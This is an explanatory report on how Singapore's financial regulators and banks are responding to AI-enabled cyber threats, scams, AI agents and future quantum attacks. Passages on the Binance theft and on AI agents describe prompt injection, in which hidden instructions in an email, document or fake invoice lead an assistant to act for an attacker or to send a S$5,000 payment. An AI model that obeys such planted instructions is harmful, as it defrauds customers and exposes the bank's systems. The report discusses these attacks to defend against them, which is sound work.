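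The bank can estimate that rate by planting known weaknesses in the copy and counting how many the exercise finds. If it finds seven out of ten, the bank has a rough rate for weaknesses of that kind, but not for more unusual ones.

A report with no findings can mean that little testing took place. The AI agent may have refused the task, or the bank's firewall may have blocked it in the first minute. Before accepting the result, an assessor should ask for the log and check whether either happened.

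Yu and colleagues found that testers using the same AI setup tended to follow similar attack paths, so repeating a test with that setup is likely to miss much of what the first test missed. A second test is more useful if it uses a different model or is done by a skilled person working without one. If every key FI in the sector used the same model, they might all get clean reports despite having the same flaw, and sharing their lessons would not reveal it.

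A report that finds no weaknesses also goes out of date as the bank changes its software and attackers get better models. Until MAS specifies how often banks should test, a bank could reasonably repeat the exercise every year, after any major change to the system, and whenever a new model clearly outperforms the one it used last time.

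## Writing the risk assessment and action plan for the regulator

A key FI will need its red-teaming results for the written assessment and action plan that MAS announced in July. Chia said MAS would "soon" issue its supervisory expectations for these documents. By 5 December 2026, more than four months later, MAS did not appear to have published those expectations, though it may have sent them directly to the institutions.

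Only an outline of the requirements is public. Chia said key financial institutions will have to submit "comprehensive assessments and action plans" against AI-enabled cyber threats, based on a risk assessment framework, a consistent method for judging how likely each kind of attack is and how much harm it would do. The documents should cover an institution's ability to find and patch vulnerabilities at scale, test system changes before making them, and restore critical services after a disruption. Chia gave no deadline, format or schedule for updates. Banks can start anyway, because most of the work is measuring their own systems, and they will need those measurements whatever template MAS chooses.

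### The three abilities a plan must address

| Ability | What the bank needs to find out | Useful measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Patching at scale | Whether it repairs flaws as fast as it confirms them, and how long urgent ones stay open | Flaws confirmed and repaired each month; days from a patch's release to the last server |
| Testing changes | Whether it can test an urgent patch quickly without missing serious faults | Hours for the shortened test; share of changes that cause an incident |
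| Restoring services | Whether it can rebuild a service after an attack on both live systems and backups | Hours taken in the last full rehearsal, against MAS's four-hour target |

Different teams usually manage these abilities, and a bank that assesses them separately can miss how they affect each other. Suppose a bank installs ten patches a month on a critical system, and one patch in a hundred causes a 40-minute outage. That comes to 48 minutes of downtime a year. If the bank triples its patching and the failure rate stays the same, downtime rises to two hours and 24 minutes, more than half of the four hours MAS allows. A plan to patch faster therefore also needs to include better testing or faster recovery.

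Chia's list leaves out detecting intruders, managing suppliers and controlling the bank's own AI tools. A bank should still cover all three because they affect how far an attacker gets.

### What a usable plan contains

It is easier to check a plan that starts from specific attacks. A retail bank might begin with these four scenarios:

- a software maker patches a flaw in the product behind the bank's login page, and an attacker has a working exploit that evening;
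- an intruder with a contractor's stolen password uses an AI agent to move through the network over a weekend;
- an attacker breaks into a company that runs a shared payment system, and the bank has to disconnect from it;
- an attacker takes control of the bank's internal AI assistant.

For each scenario, the bank lists the critical services that would stop or leak data, and traces the systems and suppliers they depend on. It then measures how well it would cope today. Each gap between that result and what the service needs must have an owner, a deadline and a test of whether it has been closed. ACT could supply a common set of scenarios, since MAS and ABS made guidance part of its job, and MAS could then compare banks' answers.

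Measuring matters because self-assessment is unreliable. Before the October 2023 outage, managers at DBS and Citi could truthfully have reported that they had recovery plans and backup sites. A full rehearsal might have exposed the network faults that delayed the switch to those sites.

Suppose the first draft of a bank's plan says, "We will enhance patch management to address AI-enabled threats." Nobody could show that the bank had failed to do this. To make the entry checkable, the bank first names a service, such as customer login and payments. Suppose this service runs on 40 internet-facing servers, 34 run by the bank and six by a supplier. According to records from the past year, critical patches took 11 days to reach the bank's servers and 26 days to reach the supplier's.

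Next the bank sets a target for patching. Three days is reasonable for exposed systems, in line with the American rule for the most dangerous flaws, with a temporary firewall rule in place within 24 hours. The bank should measure the time until the last server is patched, not the median. If it gets its own 34 servers down to three days and the supplier doesn't improve, the median across all 40 is three days, and the bank could report success to its board while six servers stay unpatched for almost four weeks. It should count from the day the software maker releases the patch, because otherwise a bank that takes four days to notice a release could leave those days out.

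The owner must be able to approve downtime and spend money. The supplier's engineers don't work for the bank, so the six outside servers need a different owner who can renegotiate the contract or move the service elsewhere.

| Part of the entry | First draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Service | None | Customer login and payments, 40 servers |
| Measured gap | None | 11 days on the bank's servers, 26 on the supplier's |
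| Commitment | "Enhance patch management" | Critical patches on every server within three days of release; temporary protection within 24 hours |
| Owner | None | Head of digital platforms; head of supplier management for the six outside servers |
| Date | None | 31 March 2027 for the bank's servers, 30 June for the supplier's |
| Test of success | None | Internal audit checks server records for every critical patch in the following quarter, and counts one late server as a miss |

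The plan should also list the gaps that will cost too much to close, with the name of the person who accepted each risk and the date when the bank will review it. That review may need to come early. In June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) warned business leaders that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years", in the version America's NSA published. An annual review is too slow on its own, so a bank could also reopen the plan whenever a new model does much better on published hacking tests.

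### The board's part

CSA addressed its letter of 5 May to boards and senior leaders. Tan Kiat How told Parliament the same day that organisations should not leave the subject to IT teams alone, Oh reported. The letter urged each owner of critical information infrastructure to commission a review of five questions. Directors who aren't engineers can still ask for evidence on each question.

| CSA's question | Evidence a director could ask for |
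|---|---|
| Do risk assessments properly account for AI-enabled threats? | The time from patch to exploit that the bank assumes, and when it last changed that figure |
| Can the organisation see all its critical systems and its dependence on third parties? | The number of machines that a network scan found and the records lacked |
| Are vulnerability management and incident response fast enough? | Days to patch the slowest exposed server; hours to notice the last simulated intruder |
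| Does the organisation govern its own AI tools properly? | A list of tools that can read sensitive data or change live systems, and who can switch each one off |
| Where could AI strengthen defences, including code security? | Trial results against the existing scanner, with false alarms |

CSA also expected management to put more resources into cybersecurity where necessary. Some decisions that follow a review belong with the board because they trade one harm against another. For example, patching every exposed server within three days may mean taking the banking app offline for an hour on a weeknight, and the security team shouldn't have to decide alone whether customers will accept that.

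On 22 July the minister Josephine Teo announced a revised Cybersecurity Code of Practice, due to take effect by the end of the month, that makes board oversight a stricter legal duty for infrastructure owners. Before the revision, an owner needed at least one director with knowledge of cybersecurity risks. The revised code makes the whole board accountable, according to *Singapore tightens rules governing critical services sectors to counter AI cyber threats* (Lee, 2026). Boards must also maintain a documented cyber resilience framework and review it at least once a year. The framework sets out how much risk the organisation will tolerate and how it will reduce harm and recover.

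When a whole board is accountable, each director may assume that a colleague has read the security report. A bank would benefit from keeping the knowledgeable director it already has and having the full board vote on the largest risks it accepts.

The code also requires owners to obtain level 5 of the Cyber Trust mark, CSA's highest certification, by the end of 2027 for systems outside the critical infrastructure that support their business. Level 5 requires preparedness in all 22 of the scheme's domains, including governance, asset protection and secure access. Covering these other systems is sensible because an intruder can start with an office computer and work towards the payment system. A certificate is evidence that an assessor found the required controls on a particular date, but a plan shouldn't cite it as proof of how fast the bank patches or how soon its staff would notice an intruder.

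### Where a bank answers to both CSA and MAS

A bank that owns critical information infrastructure has to satisfy both agencies about the same systems.

| Subject | CSA | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and planning | Resilience framework, with a board review at least once a year | Assessment and action plan from key FIs |
| Monitoring | A government detection tool, with a wider rollout planned | Continuous monitoring of critical systems, proposed in June |
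| Cloud and suppliers | A binding cloud code, promised for later in 2026 | Third-party risk Guidelines, on which MAS consulted in March |
| Serious incidents | A report under the Cybersecurity Act | Notice within one hour and a report within 14 days |

A centre in the defence ministry developed the detection tool, and some critical systems already run it. After the UNC3886 attacks on the telecom operators, the government plans to extend it to all 11 sectors, Lee reported. CSA is writing companion guides to the cloud code with Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. The infrastructure owner remains responsible for compliance, so a bank can't pass this responsibility to its cloud provider.

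A bank can meet most of these demands with one register of gaps that shows which agency asked about each. Two sets of documents are more likely to contradict each other. If a bank promises MAS that it will patch exposed servers within three days, but its resilience framework for CSA allows 14 days, an examiner at either agency could fairly ask which deadline the engineers follow.

MAS's revised template for incident reports includes elements of an international format from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS issues circular on financial institution incident reporting* (2026). A bank that operates in several countries should therefore be able to reuse more of its reporting work, though it still has to send CSA a separate report.

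### The institution's own AI as a way in

CSA's question about an organisation's own AI tools became more pressing on 29 October 2026, when thieves took $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. Binance said the attackers had spent months infiltrating its systems (Slashdot, *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews*, 2026). They used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools (Constantin, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, 2026), and got in partly through an employee's compromised computer (Betz, *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto*, 2026).

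Binance afterwards rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials, according to Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*. Its co-chief executive, Richard Teng, said it had replenished 98% of the affected assets. If those assets were worth the full $6.34 billion, about $127 million had not been replenished. The replenished assets were not necessarily recovered, because a company can replace lost assets with its own money.

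Fake interviews and tampered software are old methods, and faster patching does little against either. An internal AI tool is useful to an intruder because of the systems and data it can reach. Suppose a bank gives 300 engineers an assistant that can read all the bank's code and start software releases. An intruder on one engineer's laptop would normally get only that engineer's access. But if the assistant runs under its own account, with the combined access all 300 engineers need, the intruder can use it to get the other engineers' access too.

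An attacker may not need a laptop if they use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in an email or document that the assistant will read. The assistant then treats those instructions as if the user had typed them. A bank can limit the damage from both kinds of attack by restricting the assistant to its user's permissions and requiring a second person to approve releases and payments on a separate device. It can test these controls by giving its red team an ordinary engineer's login and seeing how much they obtain through the assistant.

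MAS published Guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October, three weeks before the theft. They apply to all financial institutions and all types of AI, in proportion to the risk. They also make institutions accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide.

Institutions can adopt the Guidelines in phases. Sections 3 and 4 apply from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028, according to Tan's *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* describes the 2027 phase as oversight and risk management systems, and the 2028 phase as life cycle controls and capability. Practical controls on a tool like the assistant above may therefore not be due until almost two years after the Binance theft. MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for agentic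 AI, which takes actions as well as answering questions.

A bank shouldn't wait for either date before restricting its most powerful tools. CSA issued guidance on securing AI agents in October 2025. In March 2026, MAS announced a toolkit developed by a group of financial institutions and other companies, including a handbook that covers agents, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026).

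The 2025 draft Guidelines are also useful, although the final text may differ. CNPLaw's *Evolving regulatory expectations for AI risk management for financial institutions* lists contract terms that give a bank the right to audit its supplier and require the supplier to announce any new AI feature. The draft also called for a way to override or shut down high-risk AI. The duty to announce new features may be the most valuable of these, because a supplier can add an AI assistant to a product the bank approved years ago, and the bank's inventory would still list the product as ordinary software.

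### How other regulators have responded

Foreign authorities recognise the same threat, but several have responded by telling firms to carry out existing duties better. Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, reviewed publications by European authorities in August and decided against a separate set of expectations for frontier AI. It concluded in *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models and the Evolving Cyber Threat Landscape* (2026) that the developments reinforced existing rules.

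Australia's markets regulator, ASIC, took a similar position on 8 May. In *Open letter to AFS licensees and market participants*, its commissioner, Simone Constant, told firms to show the letter to their boards and make sure the basics worked. ASIC set out 12 steps but did not ask firms to adopt new AI-based security tools, according to Clayton Utz's *The clock is at a minute to midnight*. MAS, by contrast, asks institutions to use advanced models to defend themselves.

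The heads of the British and American cyber agencies signed the Five Eyes statement, which likewise puts the basics ahead of buying more tools (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Britain has also introduced a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge. Companies that sign it agree to make cybersecurity a board responsibility, join a free government warning service and require their suppliers to meet a basic security standard, according to DSIT (2026), the British technology department. In August the Bank of England warned that existing regulatory frameworks may not suit increasingly autonomous AI systems, according to FStech's *Singapore’s central bank launches AI risk taskforce*. In the United States, CISA's three-day patching deadline applies to federal agencies but not to banks.

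Banks in the euro area, Hong Kong, Britain and the United States already had to document their cyber risks under general rules:

| Place | Main document | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Euro area | A technology risk framework, with a review at least once a year | The supervisor, on request; for the largest banks this is the European Central Bank |
| Hong Kong | A security plan and an annual risk assessment, for designated operators of critical infrastructure | The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, for the banks it designates |
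| United Kingdom | A self-assessment of whether important services can stay within set limits on disruption | The board, which approves it, and supervisors on request |
| United States | A written information security programme, with an annual report on it | The board; examiners review the programme |

Hong Kong's rule is the closest to MAS's proposal, because operators have to submit their documents without being asked. None of the four rules is specific to frontier AI, and supervisors in all four places may have asked banks for more since, publicly or in private. Because of these rules, much of the material an international bank needs for MAS's plan should already exist at its head office. The bank will still need figures from Singapore, because a group-wide average can hide a slow local branch.

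### Whether the plans will amount to more than paperwork

Critics have reason to expect little from another round of documents. Social Cyber pointed out that 11 of ASIC's 12 steps were existing kinds of security control, and MAS's three abilities are also familiar. Banks could mostly end up describing work they should already be doing, without improving it.

Writing the plan also takes time from engineers who would otherwise be fixing flaws. If it takes 600 hours and an average repair takes four, they make 150 fewer repairs. A bank that expects MAS to punish it for missing a target will promise only what it already achieves.

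The case for pressure from MAS is that a bank bears only part of the harm caused by its own failure, so left alone it will probably spend too little on preventing it. When a large bank's payments stop, for example, shops lose sales and other banks' customers wait for money. MAS can also compare banks across the sector. A bank that takes 11 days to patch can't easily find out whether its competitors take three, but MAS can ask all of them and tell the slow ones that they are behind. A deadline from the regulator also helps a bank's security chief get money that a general warning would not.

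The 2023 outage at DBS and Citi and the incomplete downtime figures that MAS later found are both reasons to include checks in supervision. MAS would learn little from filing the new plans, and more from asking each institution for perhaps ten commitments, picking two without warning and comparing them with server records. Banks would have a reason to set ambitious targets if MAS were more lenient about misses they reported themselves than about those inspectors discovered.

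MAS also needs to limit what it collects, because a file listing the unpatched systems of every key FI would be extremely valuable to an intruder. Banks could submit the measurements, owners and dates, and keep server names and technical details on their own premises, where inspectors could read them.

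## Protecting customers from AI-enabled scams

Even if a bank closed every gap in its action plan, its customers would still lose money to scams, because most scams rely on persuading the victim to pay rather than breaking into a system. In the first half of 2026, victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of reported cases, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). AI helps scammers with this persuasion, whereas many of the banks' defences protect against thieves who have stolen a password.

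### How AI changes a scam

Many phishing messages used to be easy to spot because they were clumsily worded. Scammers can now use a language model to write fluently in the victim's language, mention their employer or a parcel they are expecting, and keep up a conversation for weeks. Voice-cloning software can imitate a person's voice from a short recording. A deepfake is an image, recording or video that AI has made or altered to imitate a real person. Some tools can produce one live during a video call.

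In March 2025, a finance director at a multinational company in Singapore joined a Zoom call with what appeared to be the company's senior executives and transferred US$499,000. The director became suspicious when the scammers asked for another US$1.4 million, and police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered the money.

The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* describes scams in which someone posing as a chief executive tells an employee about a confidential merger and introduces a "lawyer" to handle the payment. Some scammers use digital manipulation in Zoom meetings. They may also have the employee sign a non-disclosure agreement, which discourages them from asking a colleague whether the deal is real. The agreement may matter as much as the manipulated video, since the employee could uncover the scam by asking the real executive.

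Some scams also use videos or images of public figures. In September 2025 the police ordered Meta to act against Facebook scams that featured senior office holders. A second order in January 2026 covered more people and required facial recognition for notable users in Singapore. The police did not say how many of the videos were deepfakes.

MAS published a circular on deepfakes in 2025. According to the Law Society of Singapore's *Circular on Cyber Risks Associated with Generative Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, which summarises the MAS circular, deepfakes also threaten the checks that institutions make on their customers. A criminal can submit altered video when opening an account remotely, or imitate a client to authorise a payment. MAS suggested stronger document, call and video checks, deepfake detection tools, tighter controls on high-risk transactions and staff training.

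Detection tools have to keep up with each new generation of fakes, but calling back on a number already on file works however good the fake is, provided the criminal doesn't control that phone. Major retail banks now offer customers a similar check by showing a notification in the bank's app when staff call. A customer who gets a call from "the bank" without a notification has good reason to hang up. The notification doesn't protect against callers who clone a relative's voice or claim to be from a phone company.

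### Scams have fallen, but AI's share is unknown

| Period | Reported cases | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 51,501 | S$1,112.4 million |
| 2025 | 37,308 | S$913.1 million |
| First half of 2025 | 19,644 | S$500.2 million |
| First half of 2026 | 16,821 | S$410.6 million |

Chia said in July that scam cases and losses had both fallen in 2025 for the first time since 2021. Losses fell slightly in 2023, but cases rose.

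Losses fell in 2025 partly because the 2024 total included four very large cases. These accounted for S$237.9 million, the South China Morning Post reported. Without them, losses would have risen 4% in 2025, from about S$875 million. That comparison is slightly uneven, because 2025 may also have had unusually large cases, which it doesn't exclude. The 27.6% fall in the number of cases is better evidence of improvement, because a few huge losses can't distort it.

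The improvement may also have slowed. Subtracting losses in the first half of 2025 from the full-year total leaves about S$413 million for the second half, almost the same as in the first half of 2026. The comparison is rough because the police later reclassified some cases. They had originally put losses for the first half of 2025 at S$456.4 million, according to *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026* (Chua, 2026).

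The police suggest "cautiously" that public education and measures by government and industry made scams harder to carry out. The best evidence concerns online platforms. In 2025, cases involving services already under Singapore's special anti-scam rules fell by 36.5%, more than cases overall. TikTok cases rose by 37.8% in 2025, but fell by 16.2% in the first half of 2026, after the police brought TikTok under the rules that September. Cases on Carousell, an online marketplace under the same rules since 2024, rose by 17.1% over the same six months. Several measures took effect at about the same time, so the figures can't show how much each one contributed.

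Neither police brief breaks down cases or losses by whether the scammer used AI. Victims often can't tell whether AI wrote a message, so even a careful count would miss many cases. Business email compromise, in which a scammer poses as a supplier or an executive, is the category most likely to include deepfakes. Losses from it nearly tripled, from S$19.5 million in the first half of 2025 to S$57.3 million in the first half of 2026. The police list digital manipulation among the methods, but also forged sender addresses and hacked email accounts, which don't require AI. Total losses fell, but they might have fallen further without AI, so the decline doesn't show that AI has had little effect.

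### Logging in and approving a payment

For years banks confirmed logins and payments with a one-time password, a short code sent by text message. A scammer can bypass this check with a fake bank website. The victim types their password and then the code into the fake site, and the scammer enters both on the real one before the code expires.

Banks have increasingly replaced these codes with approval inside the bank's own app, using a digital token. The customer sees a request on their phone and accepts or rejects it. This stops a thief who has only the customer's password and a way to obtain their text messages, but it fails when the victim accepts the request. In one common scam, a fake courier company asks for a small redelivery fee, and victims approve the transaction with their digital tokens. A clear display of the amount and recipient helps only if the customer reads it. The token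 adds little inconvenience for customers beyond needing a suitable phone, though someone who loses that phone may be unable to pay until they have set up another.

Passkeys protect better against fake websites. A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys, with the private key stored on the customer's device and the public key registered with the service. At login, the service sends a new challenge, which the device signs with the private key after checking the customer's fingerprint, face or passcode. The passkey works only on the genuine web address, so a fake site receives nothing it can reuse. A FIDO security key, named after the industry alliance behind the standard, works the same way but keeps the private key on a small separate device.

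GovTech added passkeys to Singpass, Singapore's national digital identity, on 1 July 2026, starting with iPhone users on mobile browsers. Customers can still log in with older methods, including text-message codes, so a scammer may be able to steer a victim towards one of those. Removing the older methods would lock out some people without a suitable phone. Chia said MAS and the banks were still studying passkeys and security keys for bank logins so that they would be ready "when these are needed".

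Passkeys and in-app approval can't stop a customer from logging in properly and sending their savings to a fake investment adviser, so better authentication can prevent only some scam losses. Phishing losses fell from S$30.0 million in the first half of 2025 to S$9.6 million in the first half of 2026. This is consistent with stronger login checks working, though the police also blocked far more websites. Phishing now makes up 18% of cases but only about 2% of losses, while investment scams cost victims S$169.8 million in the same six months. Passkeys won't reduce the largest losses, but they are still worth preparing because AI could make phishing profitable again.

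### Delays and locked savings

A cooling period delays risky account changes, such as a higher transfer limit or new contact details. It works best against scams that depend on panic. A caller posing as a police officer may tell the victim to move money to a "safety account" immediately, and a delay gives the victim time to phone a relative or the real police. The delay also gives the owner of a hijacked account time to notice the change.

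A delay is much less effective against an investment scam that has lasted two months, because the victim will probably still believe in it when the delay ends. Scammers can also tell victims in advance to expect the wait. Delays also hold up honest customers, sometimes when a payment is urgent, such as a hospital deposit or the final payment on a property. The police acknowledge that these measures could affect legitimate transactions.

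Since July 2025, the police have been able to order banks to restrict the accounts of people who continue to believe a scammer after officers have intervened. They had issued 18 of these orders by 30 June 2026, so this is a last resort.

Money Lock lets a customer set aside savings that nobody, including the customer, can transfer digitally. Unlocking them takes an extra step outside ordinary online banking, typically a visit in person. If a customer with S$80,000 locks S$70,000, a thief who takes full control of the banking app can steal at most the remaining S$10,000.

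Customers had locked about S$47 billion by May 2026, almost double the amount a year earlier. By the end of June the total was close to S$49 billion across about 589,000 customers, or roughly S$83,000 each. This total is the amount digital thieves can't reach, not the amount they would otherwise have taken, since most of those customers would never have lost their savings anyway.

Money Lock fails if a scammer persuades the victim to unlock the money, although the extra step gives bank staff a chance to ask questions. Some victims already hand over cash, gold and luxury watches in person, so an in-person step will not stop everyone. Money Lock also inconveniences honest customers when they need the money quickly. It suits savings that people rarely touch, and particularly older customers, who lost an average of S$42,347 per victim, the most of any age group.

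### Spotting a scam after the customer has approved it

Fraud detection is the last check before the money leaves, and it can work even when the customer completely believes the scam. A model compares each transfer with the customer's past behaviour and with known scams, then gives it a risk score. For example, a bank might hold a S$40,000 payment to a new recipient from a retired customer who usually spends S$500 at a time. Since October 2025, major retail banks have also had rules to block or hold transfers that drain large sums from accounts with substantial balances.

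A scammer can avoid such rules by asking for several smaller payments. Business email compromise is also difficult to detect, because if a company pays a real supplier's usual monthly amount into a fraudulent account, only the account number looks new. Detection is also the safeguard that disrupts honest customers least predictably, because a bank may hold an ordinary payment without warning.

False alarms are a serious problem because scams are rare compared with honest payments. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is a scam, so a million payments include 100 scams. A detector that catches 90% of the scams and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest payments would raise 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones.

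| Honest payments wrongly flagged | Scams caught | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 of 100 | About 1,000 | About 8% |
| 0.02% | 90 of 100 | About 200 | About 31% |

Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.02% spares about 800 honest customers a delay. It also saves staff 200 hours if they spend 15 minutes on each alert. More than two-thirds of the alerts are still false, so a bank should use a short hold or a phone call before it considers freezing an account.

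### Whether banks should pool their data

The best way to reduce false alarms may be to give the model information that the customer's own bank doesn't have. Suppose a customer of one bank sends S$20,000 to an account at another. The sending bank sees a large payment to a new recipient, which could be for a used car. The receiving bank sees that the account is three weeks old and has received money from 14 strangers, and that the money is moved out within minutes. These are signs of a mule account, which criminals use to move stolen money. A model with both banks' data can stop this payment and allow a similar one to an established car dealer.

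MAS, GovTech, the police and five banks are testing this idea by training AI models on data from several banks and on data that government and private companies hold separately, to see whether the models detect scam payments better overall. Chia expects findings in 2027. The findings will guide improvements to banks' own models and help MAS decide whether to set up a shared industry service that pools data and runs the AI. In early 2027, MAS will also begin a design study on how to govern and operate such a system, according to *S’pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing* (Chiang, 2026). The design work may therefore begin before the trial has shown that the system is worth building.

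In a separate trial of a simpler form of sharing, the police gave selected banks the numbers and holders' details of accounts linked to scams. For every account the police shared, the banks found and disrupted at least one more that nobody had reported. This is encouraging, but the police did not say how many legitimate accounts the banks wrongly flagged.

The five-bank trial should therefore compare pooled models with each bank's own model plus the police list, using later payments that were not used to train either model. If the list provides most of the gain, Singapore has little reason to build a large shared database. The trial should also report false alarms, because any detector can catch more scams by flagging more payments. Even then, victims will not have reported some scams, so the models will be trained to treat those payments as legitimate.

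Pooling payment records across banks reduces customers' privacy. The records can reveal a person's illnesses, debts, religion and relationships, and a shared database would reveal more than any one bank knows. It would also be an obvious target for intruders. If one bank wrongly flagged a customer as suspicious, the flag could follow them to other banks and leave them unable to pay rent from any account.

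The banks could reduce these risks by sharing only what detection needs, such as an account's age and how money moves through it, and leaving out the customer's name and the payment description. Customers would need a quick way to challenge a flag, and the law would need to stop the operator from using the data for anything other than detecting scams. The Ministry of Home Affairs has proposed legislation to allow and protect the sharing of scam information between the police and companies.

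Developers can build anti-scam tools without seeing real customers' payments by using synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones. The Future of Finance Institute and MAS will supply this data to developers, initially for work on financial crime, according to Xinhua's *Singapore launches AI initiatives to strengthen financial sector* (2026). But synthetic data may not contain scam methods that its makers haven't noticed yet, so banks still have to test the tools on real payments.

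If every bank relied on one shared detection service, a scammer who learned to get past it could use the same trick at all of them, and an outage could weaken detection across the sector. Banks might also spend less on their own models. A sensible design would add a shared score to each bank's own detection, so that banks could keep using their own models if the shared service failed.

Scammers will also look for routes outside the system. Police have seen victims send money to accounts at payment companies, and cryptocurrency made up 16% of losses in the first half of 2026. A service limited to five banks could not track money after it left them.

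### AI agents with the customer's login

AI agents that book travel or pay bills also create a problem, because many need access to a customer's accounts. On 6 November 2026, Singapore's authorities advised people to connect only the apps an agent needs and restrict its access to sensitive accounts (Lee, 2026, *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy*). On 19 November, Chia went further, warning consumers not to give agents the login details of their financial accounts (Goh, 2026, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief*).

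Chia was concerned that a bank can't tell whether an agent has the customer's full authority, or whether it is following the customer's instructions. It is also unclear who pays if the agent makes a mistake. A scammer could exploit the bank's uncertainty with prompt injection. Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay the electricity bill, and the agent opens a fake invoice containing hidden instructions to send S$5,000 elsewhere. If the agent has the customer's login, the bank sees a payment that appears to come from the customer. A cooling period gives the agent no reason to reconsider. In-app approval still helps, but only if the customer has to approve the payment personally.

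MAS plans a "know your agent" protocol to replace shared logins. The bank would learn who the agent is, whom it represents, what it has permission to do, where it comes from and how reliable it is. The bank could then give the agent a separate secure channel with its own limits. In the electricity example, the customer might allow one payment a month of up to S$300 to the power company, and the bank would reject the S$5,000 transfer even if the agent had accepted the fake invoice.

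MAS and the Future of Finance Institute will also set up a controlled test environment, or sandbox, in which agents make payments with digital money. Participating firms will have to verify each agent's identity and authority before carrying out a transaction. Goh's report gives no launch date for the protocol, and many financial institutions have yet to set terms or channels for agents. For now, customers can let an agent prepare a payment, then log in themselves to check the recipient and send it.

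## How soon quantum computers could break bank encryption

Passkeys, which protect logins against fake websites, depend on public-key cryptography, as do payment instructions between banks, software updates and the connection between a banking app and the bank's servers. A large enough quantum computer could break the methods most of these use today. In July, Chia said some experts expected this in five to ten years, while others thought it could take less than five. Recent research makes that a sensible range to plan for, though many specialists think a later date is more likely. In December 2026, American officials gave banks another reason to hurry, which may be unrelated to quantum computers.

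### Why factoring reveals an RSA key

An RSA public key contains two numbers, N and e. With the small primes p = 5 and q = 11, N is 5 × 11 = 55, and e can be 3. To send the message "2", a customer's app raises 2 to the power 3 and transmits 8. To decrypt it, the bank needs a private number d for which 3 × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1) × (q − 1), which is 40. The number 27 works, because 3 × 27 = 81. The bank raises 8 to the 27th power, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, which is 2.

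The numbers 55 and 3 are public, but calculating the 40 requires p and q. An attacker who factors 55 can therefore find d almost immediately. They can then read messages encrypted with the bank's public key and, because RSA signatures also use d, sign messages as the bank.

Shor's algorithm finds the factors by looking for a repeating pattern. For example, dividing successive powers of 2 by 55 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 9 and so on, which reach 1 at the 20th power and then repeat. Halfway through the cycle, at the 10th power, the remainder is 34. The numbers on either side of it, 33 and 35, share the factors 11 and 5 with 55, respectively. Some starting numbers don't work, and the algorithm then tries another.

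An ordinary computer can count to 20, but when N has 600 digits the cycle is far too long to step through. A quantum computer combines a huge number of powers in one state and makes the parts interfere like waves, so that a measurement is likely to reveal the cycle's length. It can't read out all the individual remainders, so the method works only for problems with this kind of hidden pattern.

In elliptic-curve cryptography, the public key is a point on a curve, reached by adding a fixed starting point to itself a secret number of times. The private key is that number, which Shor's algorithm can recover. Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys, typically 256 bits compared with 2,048, which makes them faster to use but easier for a quantum computer to break.

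Symmetric encryption, in which both sides hold the same secret key, is in much less danger. The best general quantum attack, Grover's algorithm, reduces the search for a 128-bit key from 2¹²⁸ possibilities to roughly 2⁶⁴ steps. At a million steps a second, that would take hundreds of thousands of years. A 256-bit key would require about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is infeasible. But two computers often use a public-key method to agree on their symmetric key, and an attacker who breaks that exchange gets the symmetric key.

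| Banking function | What public-key methods do | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| App and website connections | Agree a secret key and prove the server's identity | Read recorded traffic or impersonate the bank |
| Payment instructions between institutions | Sign each instruction | Forge one |
| Passkey logins | Sign the login challenge | Log in as a customer whose public key they have |
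| Software updates | Prove who wrote the update | Pass off malicious software as genuine |
| Chip cards | Prove a card is genuine when a terminal is offline | Make a counterfeit that passes the offline check |
| Links to data centres and suppliers | Agree a secret key | Read copied customer records |

### How large a machine it would take

A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a computer's bit, is easily disturbed. Good ones make an error roughly once in a thousand operations, but breaking RSA-2048 takes billions. Engineers therefore combine many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit and constantly check them for errors.

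In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025) lowered the estimate to under a million qubits, with a running time of less than a week. Both estimates assume qubits on a flat grid that interact only with their neighbours, one error per thousand operations, and a round of error checks every microsecond, so the reduction in qubits came entirely from better methods.

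Two papers from March 2026 concern breaking elliptic-curve cryptography. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, by Babbush and colleagues, mostly at Google, assumes similar hardware and estimates that fewer than 500,000 qubits would be enough. The team withheld the details of its method but published a mathematical proof that it had one. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, by Cain and colleagues, assumes qubits made from atoms that lasers can move around. Moving the atoms allows more compact error correction, but they work much more slowly than Google's superconducting circuits.

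| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | About 26,000 | A few days |

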